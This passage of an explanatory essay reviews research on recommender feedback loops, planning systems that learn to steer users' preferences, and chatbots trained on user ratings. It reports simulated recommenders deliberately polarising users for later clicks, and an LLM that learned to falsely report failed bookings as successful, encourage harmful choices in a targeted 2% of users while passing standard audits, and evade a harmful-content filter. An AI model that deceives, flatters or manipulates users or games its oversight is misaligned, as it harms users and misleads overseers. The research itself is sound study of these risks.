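| Fixed tastes, with some exploration | 50% | 58% | 59% |

An analyst who saw only the rising share of jazz could not tell the first row from the second. All of this can happen even if the system gains nothing by shifting tastes. The app in the example counts plays without accounting for how often it offered each kind of music. If it divided plays by offers, it would recover the true figures of 55% and 50%. But it could still fill the feed with jazz if it always chose the kind with the higher figure, so accurate estimates do not guarantee variety.

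### What a simulation can show

Real systems have thousands of categories and much more advanced models, so researchers study the loop by simulation. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) trained a range of recommenders on the real purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They then had simulated users continue these histories.

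Each time an artificial user picks an item, the user follows the recommender with a fixed probability. Otherwise the user picks from a personal list, of which 40% is popular with everyone, 40% comes from the user's own past choices, and 20% is new. After each period, the researchers retrain the recommender on everything the users have chosen.

In an earlier version of this work, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, the same group (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used only the Amazon data and concluded that the loop makes each person's purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on fewer products. The 2026 paper revises the finding about individual variety. Users who follow recommendations more often make more varied purchases than users who follow them less, but when the same users are tracked over time, their purchases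 become less varied with every recommender and in both datasets.

Both statements can be true. Suppose people who often follow recommendations start out buying 10 kinds of product and end up buying 8, while people who follow them occasionally go from 7 to 5. Comparing the two groups only at the end would suggest that recommendations broaden what people buy, even though both groups' purchases narrowed.

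In the simulation, how often users follow the recommender mainly affects how varied their choices are, and has little effect on how quickly that variety declines. Part of the decline may come from the rule for independent choices, since a user who draws 40% of the options from past choices will tend to repeat them.

A simulation can show that an assumed mechanism is enough to produce a pattern. It can also compare recommenders on identical users over simulated years, which no platform would let outsiders do with real customers. But it cannot show that people follow the assumed rules. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the model of how users choose significantly altered the predictions about variety. Their own simulated users choose by a formula based on popularity, past behaviour and chance. The formula has no term for enjoyment, so the results describe what users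 would pick but don't show whether their tastes have changed. The Spotify podcast experiment, which also found narrower listening, is better evidence of narrowing in real people, but it lasted only two weeks.

### The campaign that kept people awake

Over eight days in the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its users to go to bed. The platform had more than 400 million daily users, who spent an average of about 1.8 hours a day on it. It recruited 28 celebrities to record videos of under thirty seconds, in which they spoke to viewers as if to a friend, told them it was late and encouraged them to sleep.

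The platform randomly chose 10% of its users for the campaign. Between one and five in the morning, it slightly raised the reminder videos' ranking scores for each of these users until one of the videos appeared in that user's feed. The other 90% kept the ordinary ranking. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 people from each group.

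Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the campaign group and overall use by 2.18%. These averages include many people who never saw a reminder, because the bonus only made reminders more likely to appear. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came from the people who saw a reminder only because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by 93%.

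The effect outlasted the campaign. Overall use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference became too small to detect. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

One short video seems unlikely to nearly double someone's late-night viewing for a week, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effects look unusually large for such a small change. They also treat each person's eight days as separate observations, which overstates the precision of the results. But the rise in late-night use would be far larger than chance could explain even if each person behaved identically on all eight days. Two checks also gave the expected results. Use did not differ between the groups among people who never opened the app late at night, and the campaign did not affect live broadcasts, which are not part of the short-video ranking.

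### Why a reminder might have this effect

Luo and colleagues propose that the platform had been showing some people too few videos of a kind they liked. Because these people rarely saw celebrity videos, they gave the system little evidence that they wanted more, so it kept showing them few. When the reminder appeared, some viewers watched it with interest, the next round of training took account of their response, and the feed improved. The researchers call this forced exploration. The celebrity videos were in a similar position to the essay ranked nine-hundredth, except that the reminder brought them to viewers' attention.

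The researchers did not observe the system's internal estimates, so they looked at its recommendations for signs that it had learned. Among 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain more of the feed. Over the following eight weeks, games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07% and anime from 3.19% to 3.27%, while books fell from 1.26% to 1.23%. This pattern is hard to explain if people merely found the reminder striking, because that effect should fade quickly and be limited to videos closely related to the reminder.

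Other evidence fits the explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% to 2.04% of recommendations after the campaign, a much smaller change than for games. If the system had learned of a hidden taste for celebrities, celebrity entertainment should have gained the most. The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the system would be least certain about them. The changes were largest for this group on average, but the differences between them and the people who had seen the most celebrity videos are not statistically significant.

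People also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices within each category. They cannot rule out that friendly messages from celebrities made people like the platform more overall, although the lack of any effect on live broadcasts is evidence against this.

A change in people's hours could also explain part of the pattern. The ranking depends partly on the time of day. If feeds at three in the morning contain more games and fewer books, people who have got into the habit of staying up will see more games, even if the system has learned nothing new about their tastes. Habit would also help explain why the effect lasted longest late at night. Luo and colleagues reply that habit should repeat old viewing patterns, not rearrange them, but that reply is weaker if the habit is staying up late.

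### Discovery or harm?

If Luo and colleagues are right, the system detected tastes that viewers may already have known they had. A woman who enjoys watching comedians, for example, probably knew that before the campaign. The system then changed what it offered her. Her tastes may not have changed, and the main difference is in her feed.

Such a change can still be good for her. If she spends an hour on the app anyway, she is better off watching videos she likes than videos she tolerates. Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between people and content, but their evidence is that people watched more, which a more compulsive feed would also cause.

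The timing is a reason to suspect harm. The extra viewing was concentrated in the hours when the platform itself had decided people would be better off asleep, and it had begun the campaign partly because late-night viewing can cause sleep deprivation. But some viewers work night shifts or don't have to get up early, and they may not have been harmed.

Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep, regret or satisfaction, and they say the effect on welfare remains an open question. Researchers could settle much of it by letting both groups limit their use for the following night, as in the digital addiction experiment. If people in the campaign group were keener to restrict their late-night use, they would be acting on an impulse they did not endorse when they used the new feed.

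The campaign suggests that platforms can misjudge their own efforts to do good. The share of people who received a reminder was eight times as high in the campaign group, so a manager who counted only reminders delivered would have called the campaign a success. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to uncover tastes their systems have missed, though they acknowledge that this would conflict with the purpose of a campaign meant to get people off the app.

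### A million random feeds

One boosted video had changed about one in 400 of a day's recommendations, but Kalra (2024), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the whole feed. Working with an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which had nearly 200 million users, she gave a million randomly chosen people random posts, while four million others kept their personalised feeds. She focused on toxic posts, especially political posts attacking India's Muslim minority. She identified toxic posts with a Google tool that scores how rude or hateful a text is.

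The experiment tests how much people's behaviour depends on the posts they see. If people share hateful posts mainly because the algorithm shows them such posts, a month of seeing fewer should make them less inclined to share the ones they still see.

| Outcome in the first month | Change with a random feed |
|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Rate at which people shared the toxic posts they viewed | +18% |
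| Time spent on the platform | −35% |

Sharing fell by less than viewing, so the sharing rate rose. Kalra attributes this to people who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment, some of whom searched for posts that the feed no longer showed them. People already want the posts they search for, so the sharing rate can rise without anyone becoming more hateful. The heaviest viewers of toxic content were also likely to leave the platform and reported spending more time on others.

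Kalra then fitted a model of why people share posts, including their wish to fit in with their group. She estimates that a 1% fall in exposure to toxic content lowers toxic sharing by 0.16%. At that rate, 27% less exposure would reduce toxic sharing by about 5%. Much of the 20% fall therefore seems to come from people using the platform less rather than from losing interest in sharing such posts.

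She also surveyed about 8,000 people afterwards. Political attitudes were nearly identical in the two groups. An index of progressive views averaged 14% in the control group, and the survey was large enough to rule out an increase of even one percentage point in the treatment group.

When the experiment changed what people were offered, they went looking for what they had liked before. This is strong evidence that tastes can survive a month of different exposure, but weaker evidence about how those tastes arose. Someone who has watched hostile videos for three years may have acquired the taste from the feed and then kept it when the feed changed. Removing a familiar kind of content also differs from introducing a new kind, and a month may be too short for either to have much effect.

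The results from India and China seem to conflict, since replacing everything in the feed left attitudes unchanged in India, while boosting one video in China altered behaviour for weeks. This may be because the recommender in China kept learning from people's responses and adjusting what it offered, so the effect could persist in the feed even if no viewer had changed. In India, Kalra had switched personalisation off, so the feed could not adapt to people's first reactions. Effects can also persist in the feed on X, where accounts that people begin to follow under one ranking stay in their feeds under the next.

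### Arranging what people learn about themselves

A recommender can influence what people believe about their own tastes without changing the tastes. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, analyse this mathematically. Their consumer has fixed tastes but does not know them. Each experience combines several features, and she knows only how much she enjoyed the whole:

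enjoyment = a known baseline + the sum, over features, of amount × true value + chance

The consumer estimates the value of each feature from everything she has consumed so far, as a statistician would fit a line to data. She learns only when an experience is better or worse than she expected.

Suppose a viewer thinks a thriller plot is worth 3 to her and a famous actor 1, but the plot is actually worth 1 and the actor 3. If we ignore the baseline and chance, a thriller with a famous actor gives her 4, as she expected, so she could watch a hundred of them without discovering her mistake. One thriller with unknown actors would reveal it, because she would expect 3 and get 1. A provider that knew about her mistake could hide it from her by always offering the two features together, and she would remain satisfied.

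Bundles can also make a mistake worse. Suppose she thinks the plot is worth 2 and the actor 1, while the true values are again 1 and 3. She expects the film to give her 3, but it gives her 4. If she can't tell from her past viewing which feature accounts for the extra 1, she may split it equally between them and raise her estimate of the plot to 2.5, further from the truth.

A provider can affect how quickly people learn their own tastes without knowing those tastes itself. Della Lena and colleagues prove that a provider without this knowledge slows learning most by continuing to offer the combinations of features that already dominate a person's past consumption, and speeds it up most by breaking up features that have usually appeared together. A provider that does know a person's tastes and mistakes teaches her the most by offering features one at a time. More experience is therefore not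 always more informative, since ten films that separate plot from cast can teach her more than a hundred that combine them.

The model describes what a provider could do, but does not show that any platform does it. The researchers' illustrations are Microsoft's bundling of its browser with Windows and Netflix's control over both production and recommendation. A provider does not always gain from its customers' mistakes. In the researchers' analysis of a monopolist, mistaken tastes can reduce both consumer surplus and profits, because people end up with products that suit them badly.

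The practical suggestion is for recommenders to include some items that break up familiar combinations. For the jazz listener, these might be a soul record with the same saxophonist or a jazz standard sung by a folk singer, so that she can find out whether she likes the genre, the instrument or the song. But the model assumes that her true tastes never change, so it can only describe how she discovers them. If repeated listening changes what she enjoys, her dislike of an album in January is no longer good evidence of her tastes in July, and an estimate that weights both months equally will be wrong however varied the music was.

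## Whether a system that plans ahead learns to steer its users

A music app can change a listener's taste by filling her feed with jazz without gaining anything from the change. But suppose a platform rewards its recommender for total engagement over months, and people with strong, settled tastes click more reliably than people with mild, varied ones. Hardening users' tastes may then increase the recommender's total reward, even if it loses some clicks along the way.

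The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument well known, notably in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to Russell, whom the New Statesman quotes, recommendation algorithms learned to raise clicks by modifying "the user's mind" so that people became more predictable, whereas designers had expected them to show people more of what they already liked. People with extreme views are easier to predict, he argues, so the algorithms get more clicks by making people more extreme.

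Mathematics and simulation can show whether changing people would help a recommender meet its objective, and whether the system could discover this, but they cannot show whether the recommenders in actual use are changing people for this reason.

### Rewards that come later

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to take actions that lead to more total reward. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Eating a power pellet earns few points, but it lets the player eat the ghosts for a while, which earns many. A program learns to go for the pellet if it is trained on the score for the whole game rather than just the next few points. In a recommender, the actions are recommendations and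 the reward is usually engagement.

Designers use a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, to set how much later rewards count:

total = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

If γ is 0, only the response to the next item counts, and the recommender is myopic. If γ is 0.999, a click 30 recommendations from now counts 97% as much as a click now.

Suppose a platform picks one of two kinds of content in each of ten rounds. Content N, ordinary news, always gets 0.6 clicks on average. Content X, by an angry commentator, gets 0.5 at first, but each showing makes the viewer keener on it, so it gets 0.1 more the next time, up to 0.9. A system that maximizes clicks only in the current round shows N every time, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and gets 6.0 in total. A system that plans all ten rounds, with later clicks counting in full, shows X every time and gets 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7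 + 0.8 + (6 × 0.9) = 8.0, which is higher only because showing X has changed the viewer.

| Rounds the system plans for | Clicks from N every time | Clicks from X every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Changing the viewer starts to bring the system a net gain in clicks at four rounds. If the system discounts later clicks over the ten rounds, changing the viewer is worthwhile once the discount factor γ is above about 0.52.

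The system can learn this without representing what the viewer thinks or wants. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. For the first of the ten rounds, the estimates would settle at 8.0 for X and 7.7 for N, since a system that showed N once could still switch to X for the other nine. These estimates only summarise which clicks followed which recommendations.

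If X starts at 0.65 instead, the myopic system shows it from the first round and earns 8.55. The viewer becomes just as keen on the commentator, even though the system chooses items only for the next click. A viewer's growing more extreme is therefore not evidence of planning, because extreme content may also get more clicks straight away. Better evidence would be a system that, early on, shows an item less likely to get a click because of how that item will change the viewer.

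### When selection replaces planning

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how keeping a recommender myopic can fail to stop it from steering its users. If engineers judge a system by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. An ordinary myopic learner may never discover the second method, but the incentive is still there, and a change in the training method can lead the system to act on it.

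The simplest demonstration is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, without users, in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the program's payoff by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic program should still defect, because it counts only the current round. Cooperating is like showing content X, which also means a small loss now for a larger gain later.

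Myopic programs trained in the ordinary way did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to every learner's settings. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied, so large populations often ended up cooperating even though no individual learner had planned anything.

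Cooperation emerged even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a program that cooperates in one round probably also cooperated in the round before, so it is collecting the reward for that earlier move when selection takes place. Q-learning can similarly credit the current move with the previous move's reward. With the discount factor at 0 and no selection between learners, it still settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five.

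Companies also select among systems. If a platform tests several versions of a myopic recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement at the end, it favours any version that happens to make users more engaged over the month. This only loosely resembles population-based training, since a company tests far fewer versions, but someone who examines only the ranking model may still miss what the whole process rewards.

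The researchers also built a toy news recommender. Each simulated user belongs to a type with its own interests, and the system guesses which kind of article the user will click. The researchers assumed that showing an article always increases interest in its topic, and that users who like the top article return more often while others drift away. Any recommender would therefore change the users' interests and the makeup of the audience. The researchers tested whether selecting among 20 learners every ten steps would make these changes larger.

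With selection, the learners' predictions became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Among learners with the same accuracy, those trained with selection caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Some of the improvement in accuracy came from losing users who were hard to predict, which a platform looking only at averages could easily mistake for better service.

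As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of any sacrifice went to the next learner. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news recommender.

### A causal definition of tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) distinguishes a system that could learn to manipulate people from one that has done so. It describes two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. The system has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. People's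 behavior therefore depends on interests that the system never observes but can still affect.

By their definition, tampering is learnable if a recommendation can change those hidden interests and the change can increase later reward. By this standard, most recommenders trained on long-term engagement could learn to tamper. A system exploits tampering only if it has learned to make at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's interests.

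In the ten-round example, if viewers never changed, content X would stay at 0.5 and the planning system would learn to show N. It shows X instead, so by this definition it exploits tampering. When X starts at 0.65, the myopic system would show X whether or not viewers changed, so it does not exploit tampering, even though the viewer ends up in the same place. The definition identifies a kind of strategy, not harm, so a system that steered people towards a taste they were glad to have would also meet it.

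The researchers then tested whether Q-learning would find such a strategy. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. The crucial assumption is that people shown articles from the opposing side become keener on articles from their own side. The researchers based this on experiments in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, though they simplified the effect heavily. They also capped every click probability at 75%.

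Suppose each opposing article multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article by 1.25 (an invented figure). Three right-wing articles would then raise that chance from 40% to the cap. The expected number of clicks would be 0.3 from those three articles and 20.25 from the next 27, all left-wing, for a total of about 20.6. Showing only left-wing articles throughout would produce an expected 12 clicks.

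With a left-wing user, the system learned to show mostly left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which helped it work out who the user was. It then switched mainly to right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, and spent the second half on left-wing ones. For right-wing users it did the reverse. It did not manipulate centrist users, whom the simulation's rules made impossible to polarise. The pattern also appeared with users who were not part of the training.

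A system that simply chased clicks would not make this early sacrifice, so the simulation is good evidence that trial and error can discover steering when steering increases long-term reward. But the researchers built in an effect that made steering rewarding. They also chose a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, and applied it to a problem with five users and three sources. Commercial systems use approximate methods on much larger problems and might never find the best strategy.

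A crude alternative also earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever source had done best. Steering may therefore have little commercial advantage even where it works. The random articles would still have polarised some simulated users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that retraining led to the manipulative strategy every time, even though a less manipulative one was almost as good.

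### Penalising preference shifts

Before releasing a new recommender, a designer could try to predict how it would affect people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues do this in their 2022 simulations by first training a model on records of what people were shown and what they chose. The model estimates each person's current preferences and how the next recommendations will change them. The researchers then run the new recommender on simulated people whose choices come from this model.

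Deciding which predicted changes are bad is harder. The researchers list some changes they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them. Their reference points are the preferences people started with and those they would have developed with a random feed. A planning recommender then learns to maximise the sum of three scores:

score = engagement by current preferences + engagement by starting preferences + engagement by random-feed preferences

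Suppose a woman who came for training advice now clicks eagerly on extreme diet videos. Those clicks earn full credit when the system is scored by her current preferences. But if the videos would have put her off at the start, showing them lowers the score under her starting preferences, which reduces the system's incentive to change what she likes.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people, whose true preferences they could know. Each person's preference is a direction on a circle, and everyone starts near 130°. People with preferences around 80° and 270° choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The simulated people also tend to adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see. The table shows the results of training the systems directly on these simulated people.

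| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The planning system without a penalty got the most engagement, by shifting people's preferences so far that their former selves would have got nothing from what they now chose. The myopic system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the planning system kept people much closer to both reference points but got about 30% less engagement. A company would notice that loss, though engagement was only 8% lower than with the ordinary myopic system.

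Real designers would have to rely on the predictive model, which made harmful systems look better than they were. An unpenalised planning system that had learned from the model scored 7.17 by the model's estimate but 3.36 by users' true preferences. The model still ranked the systems in the right order. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the setting so that a planning system would act on its incentive to change people, and that real settings may differ.

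Choosing the reference points still requires judgement, and the penalty also discourages welcome changes. A recommender that gradually introduced someone to opera, which she then enjoyed for the rest of her life, would be penalised under both reference points.

### Which self should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that no formula settles this. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order a burger. If the assistant had soothed her worries about her health until she stopped caring, she would be sincerely satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

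The paper illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate one at −100, but seeing one changes him so that he rates later ones at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them shows him conspiracy theories whenever it plans for more than two rounds, because it loses 100 once and then gains 100 in every later round, for a total of 800 over ten rounds. The researchers compare this system to recommenders trained on long-term engagement, which count each click the same way regardless of how the person has changed.

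Letting the original Bob judge would protect him, but only if the system starts serving him before he changes. If he is already a believer by then, the system will act to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. A second example, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows another problem with relying on the original self. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate.

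| Whose preferences count | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any change that ends in approval is acceptable |
| The person at the start | Early preferences become locked in, or serving them leads to later misery |
| The person as she would have been without the system | The system cannot improve on how she would have developed anyway, and may still push Derek into poetry |
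| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often the only permitted course is to do nothing |
| A self that the designers consider best | Somebody has to choose that self, and serving it may still change her |

Carroll and colleagues also consider making the system myopic, so that it considers only immediate reward. This removes influence that takes several steps or lowers reward at first. But it can encourage influence that lowers reward later, as clickbait does. Suppose a misleading headline gets 0.2 more clicks than an honest one, but each use makes readers trust the site less, so that every later headline gets 0.1 fewer. If an honest headline starts at 0.6, a myopic system uses misleading ones until nobody clicks, and gets 3.6 clicks over ten rounds, compared with 6.0 for honest headlines. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was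 one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The paper proposes allowing only systems that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system. A recommender that helped Alice find healthy food she enjoyed might pass, if both versions of her approved. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, because his two selves disagree about everything the system could do. The rule is safest but least useful when a person's preferences conflict most.

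Scoring the system by a standard fixed in advance also has a practical drawback. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a system that learns a model of what someone likes and then earns rewards for the engagement this model predicts, regardless of what she clicks. The system would gain nothing from manipulating her. But if a friend got her interested in politics, it would keep showing her almost no political content, because the model would still reflect her earlier interests.

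*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may change people, but leaves open which changes are good. It suggests one ceiling on the total shift from a baseline and another on the shift in any single step. In a simplified version, the platform in the ten-round example may raise the viewer's chance of clicking on content X by no more than 0.2, so it can show X only twice. It then earns 0.5 + 0.6 from X and 4.8 from N, a total of 5.9, which is less than the 6.0 from showing N throughout. Planning no longer leads to steering here, because the system cannot show X often enough to recover its early loss. However, the ceiling also applies to the opera lover, and somebody still has to choose the baseline.

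One option is to ask people what kinds of change they would welcome. A listener could tell her music app to broaden her tastes but not to increase her listening time. She would still be judging by her current preferences, but her choice would be explicit and she could revise it. Most of the formulas in the table can't take such instructions into account, because they evaluate what the system does but not how people feel about being changed by it.

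### How far ahead deployed recommenders plan

Platforms use reinforcement learning. In 2019, the Google researcher Minmin Chen described a YouTube algorithm called Reinforce, which was meant to widen people's tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. According to the New Statesman, she said the company could "lead the users towards a different state". Her remark shows that changing viewers was part of the purpose. But wider tastes are not obviously more predictable, and we cannot tell from the quotation how far ahead the algorithm planned or whether it succeeded.

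Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook has also begun to build reinforcement learning into its systems. The title of *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) indicates that researchers are still working on longer horizons. But a system that uses reinforcement learning does not necessarily plan months ahead, because the mathematics is the same whether a recommender gives some weight to a person watching another video this evening or to what they do next year.

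Many feeds seem to depend mainly on short-term predictions. The published ranking code of the social network X, for example, adds up the likely responses to a single post. Such a system can still change people, as content X does when it starts at 0.65. The company may also select for lasting effects when it tests new versions. But the formula doesn't reward showing a viewer a post she will ignore today in order to make her more profitable next month.

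There is still no evidence outside simulation that recommenders steer users by planning ahead. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe the evidence for rabbit holes as mixed, partly because researchers define them differently. Even if rabbit holes were common, they would not show that a system had planned to steer anyone. The Chinese bedtime campaign did change people's feeds for weeks, but Luo and colleagues attribute this to a system learning from new responses, which requires no planning. Sparr deliberately trained simulated recommenders to manipulate political opinion, but wrote that his thesis was not meant to prove that this was happening.

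A platform could test for steering by randomly assigning people to a myopic recommender or a planning one, and checking whether the planning system repeatedly showed some of them items it predicted they would ignore. After several months, it could give both groups the same varied feed and compare what they chose and what they said they wanted. If only the planning group's preferences had narrowed, and had done so after the system showed those items, Russell's argument would have strong support. If the groups differed only while their feeds differed, the system would have changed what people saw more than what they wanted.

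### Chatbots trained on user approval

Chatbots can have a similar incentive when companies train them on their users' ratings. These ratings are free, and users supply far more of them than paid reviewers could. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training might do. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it towards responses that simulated users liked and away from ones they disliked. Other language models played the users.

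In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight or a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In another, people described a temptation such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because some rated it highly for doing so. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

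The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting susceptible, describing them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the other 98% sensible advice. An auditor who read 50 conversations at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, did not detect the change.

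Safeguards only partly worked. Ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. When another language model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk people out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

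Most of this resembles content X starting at 0.65, because the harmful response earned approval immediately. In the case closest to steering, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made people more likely to go ahead and raised its later ratings. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. When they had the system optimise over up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this result to unstable training.

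No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward bad advice. The experiments show that, if such users exist, a system can learn through training to identify them and treat them differently. A recommender could learn to do the same, and a harmful strategy aimed at one user in fifty would barely affect the average across all users.

A milder version has occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Because several changes were made at once, the episode does not show how much of the flattery was due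 to the ratings.

Training on the judgements of paid reviewers can have a similar effect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on 11 models, which in 48% of cases supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The data used to train models on human preferences also tended to reward such responses. Other research, on 17 models, found that this stage of training increased sycophancy, while larger models and those trained to reason were more resistant. Sycophancy may begin earlier, since one study found it in models that had not yet received such training, though a later attempt to repeat this with OpenAI's models failed.

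People already like flattery, so none of these findings shows that a chatbot has changed what its users want. But someone who hears every day that she is right may come to dislike disagreement, and then rate honest answers lower than she once would have. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot trained with user ratings or one trained without them, follow them for months, and see whether the two groups come to rate the same honest answer differently.

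## When prediction serves the seller

A company that trains a chatbot on ratings has to keep its users pleased, but a shop can profit from a single sale that the buyer later regrets. The shop can make that sale without changing what she wants if it can predict which offer she is least likely to resist.

### A good match, persuasion and exploitation

Suppose a woman's washing machine breaks two days before her family comes to stay, and an online shop infers from her searches that she is in a hurry to replace it. If the shop puts the machines it can deliver tomorrow at the top of the list, it is using its prediction to give her a good match. If it also shows her independent test results for a more expensive machine, it is persuading her with reasons she can check. But the shop could also use her hurry against her. Knowing that people in a hurry rarely scroll, it could move the cheap machines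 to the third page, even though it can deliver those tomorrow too, then add a countdown clock and offer her a high-interest loan.

In that last case, the shop has chosen the product, the moment and the framing because she is unlikely to resist them. It could also set the price this way. If she would pay up to $700 for a machine that others get for $500, charging her $700 takes away the $200 she would have saved, even if the machine suits her perfectly. *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) cites economists who argue that targeting helps consumers when it uses their tastes, but may harm them when it reveals the most they would pay. In practice, sellers more often steer people towards different products than charge them different prices for the same one.

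### Products that look better than they are

In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) work out when a platform gains by leading buyers to worse products. In their model, a "glossy" product is a bad one whose faults stay hidden for a while. They give the example of mobile games such as Candy Crush and FarmVille. These games attract players with sophisticated graphics and early success, and their makers then sell extras inside the game. A platform can watch similar customers to learn which products will seem glossy to someone before she has tried any of them.

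A small example shows how this works. Suppose that of every 100 apps, 50 are good and worth $10 a week to the buyer, 25 are plainly bad, and 25 are bad but glossy. Bad apps are worth nothing. A plainly bad app shows its faults in the first week, while a glossy one shows none until the gloss wears off. In the model, the platform charges exactly what the buyer expects an app to be worth, so she pays $5 for the first week. If she finds no fault, she rules out the plainly bad apps and pays

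price = $10 × 50 ÷ (50 + 25) = $6.67

for the second week. If the gloss never wears off, the price stays there. If it lasts only one week, a glossy app shows its faults in the second, so after two good weeks she can be sure of the app and pays $10.

The platform has two apps, A and B, which look alike to her. It knows from its data that A is glossy and B is not. It does not know whether B is good, but an app without gloss has a 50 in 75 chance of being good. The platform sells her one app at a time for ten weeks and switches to the other if she finds a fault.

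| | Platform's expected income | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gloss lasts, A first | $65.00 | −$65.00 |
| Gloss lasts, B first | $64.44 | $2.22 |
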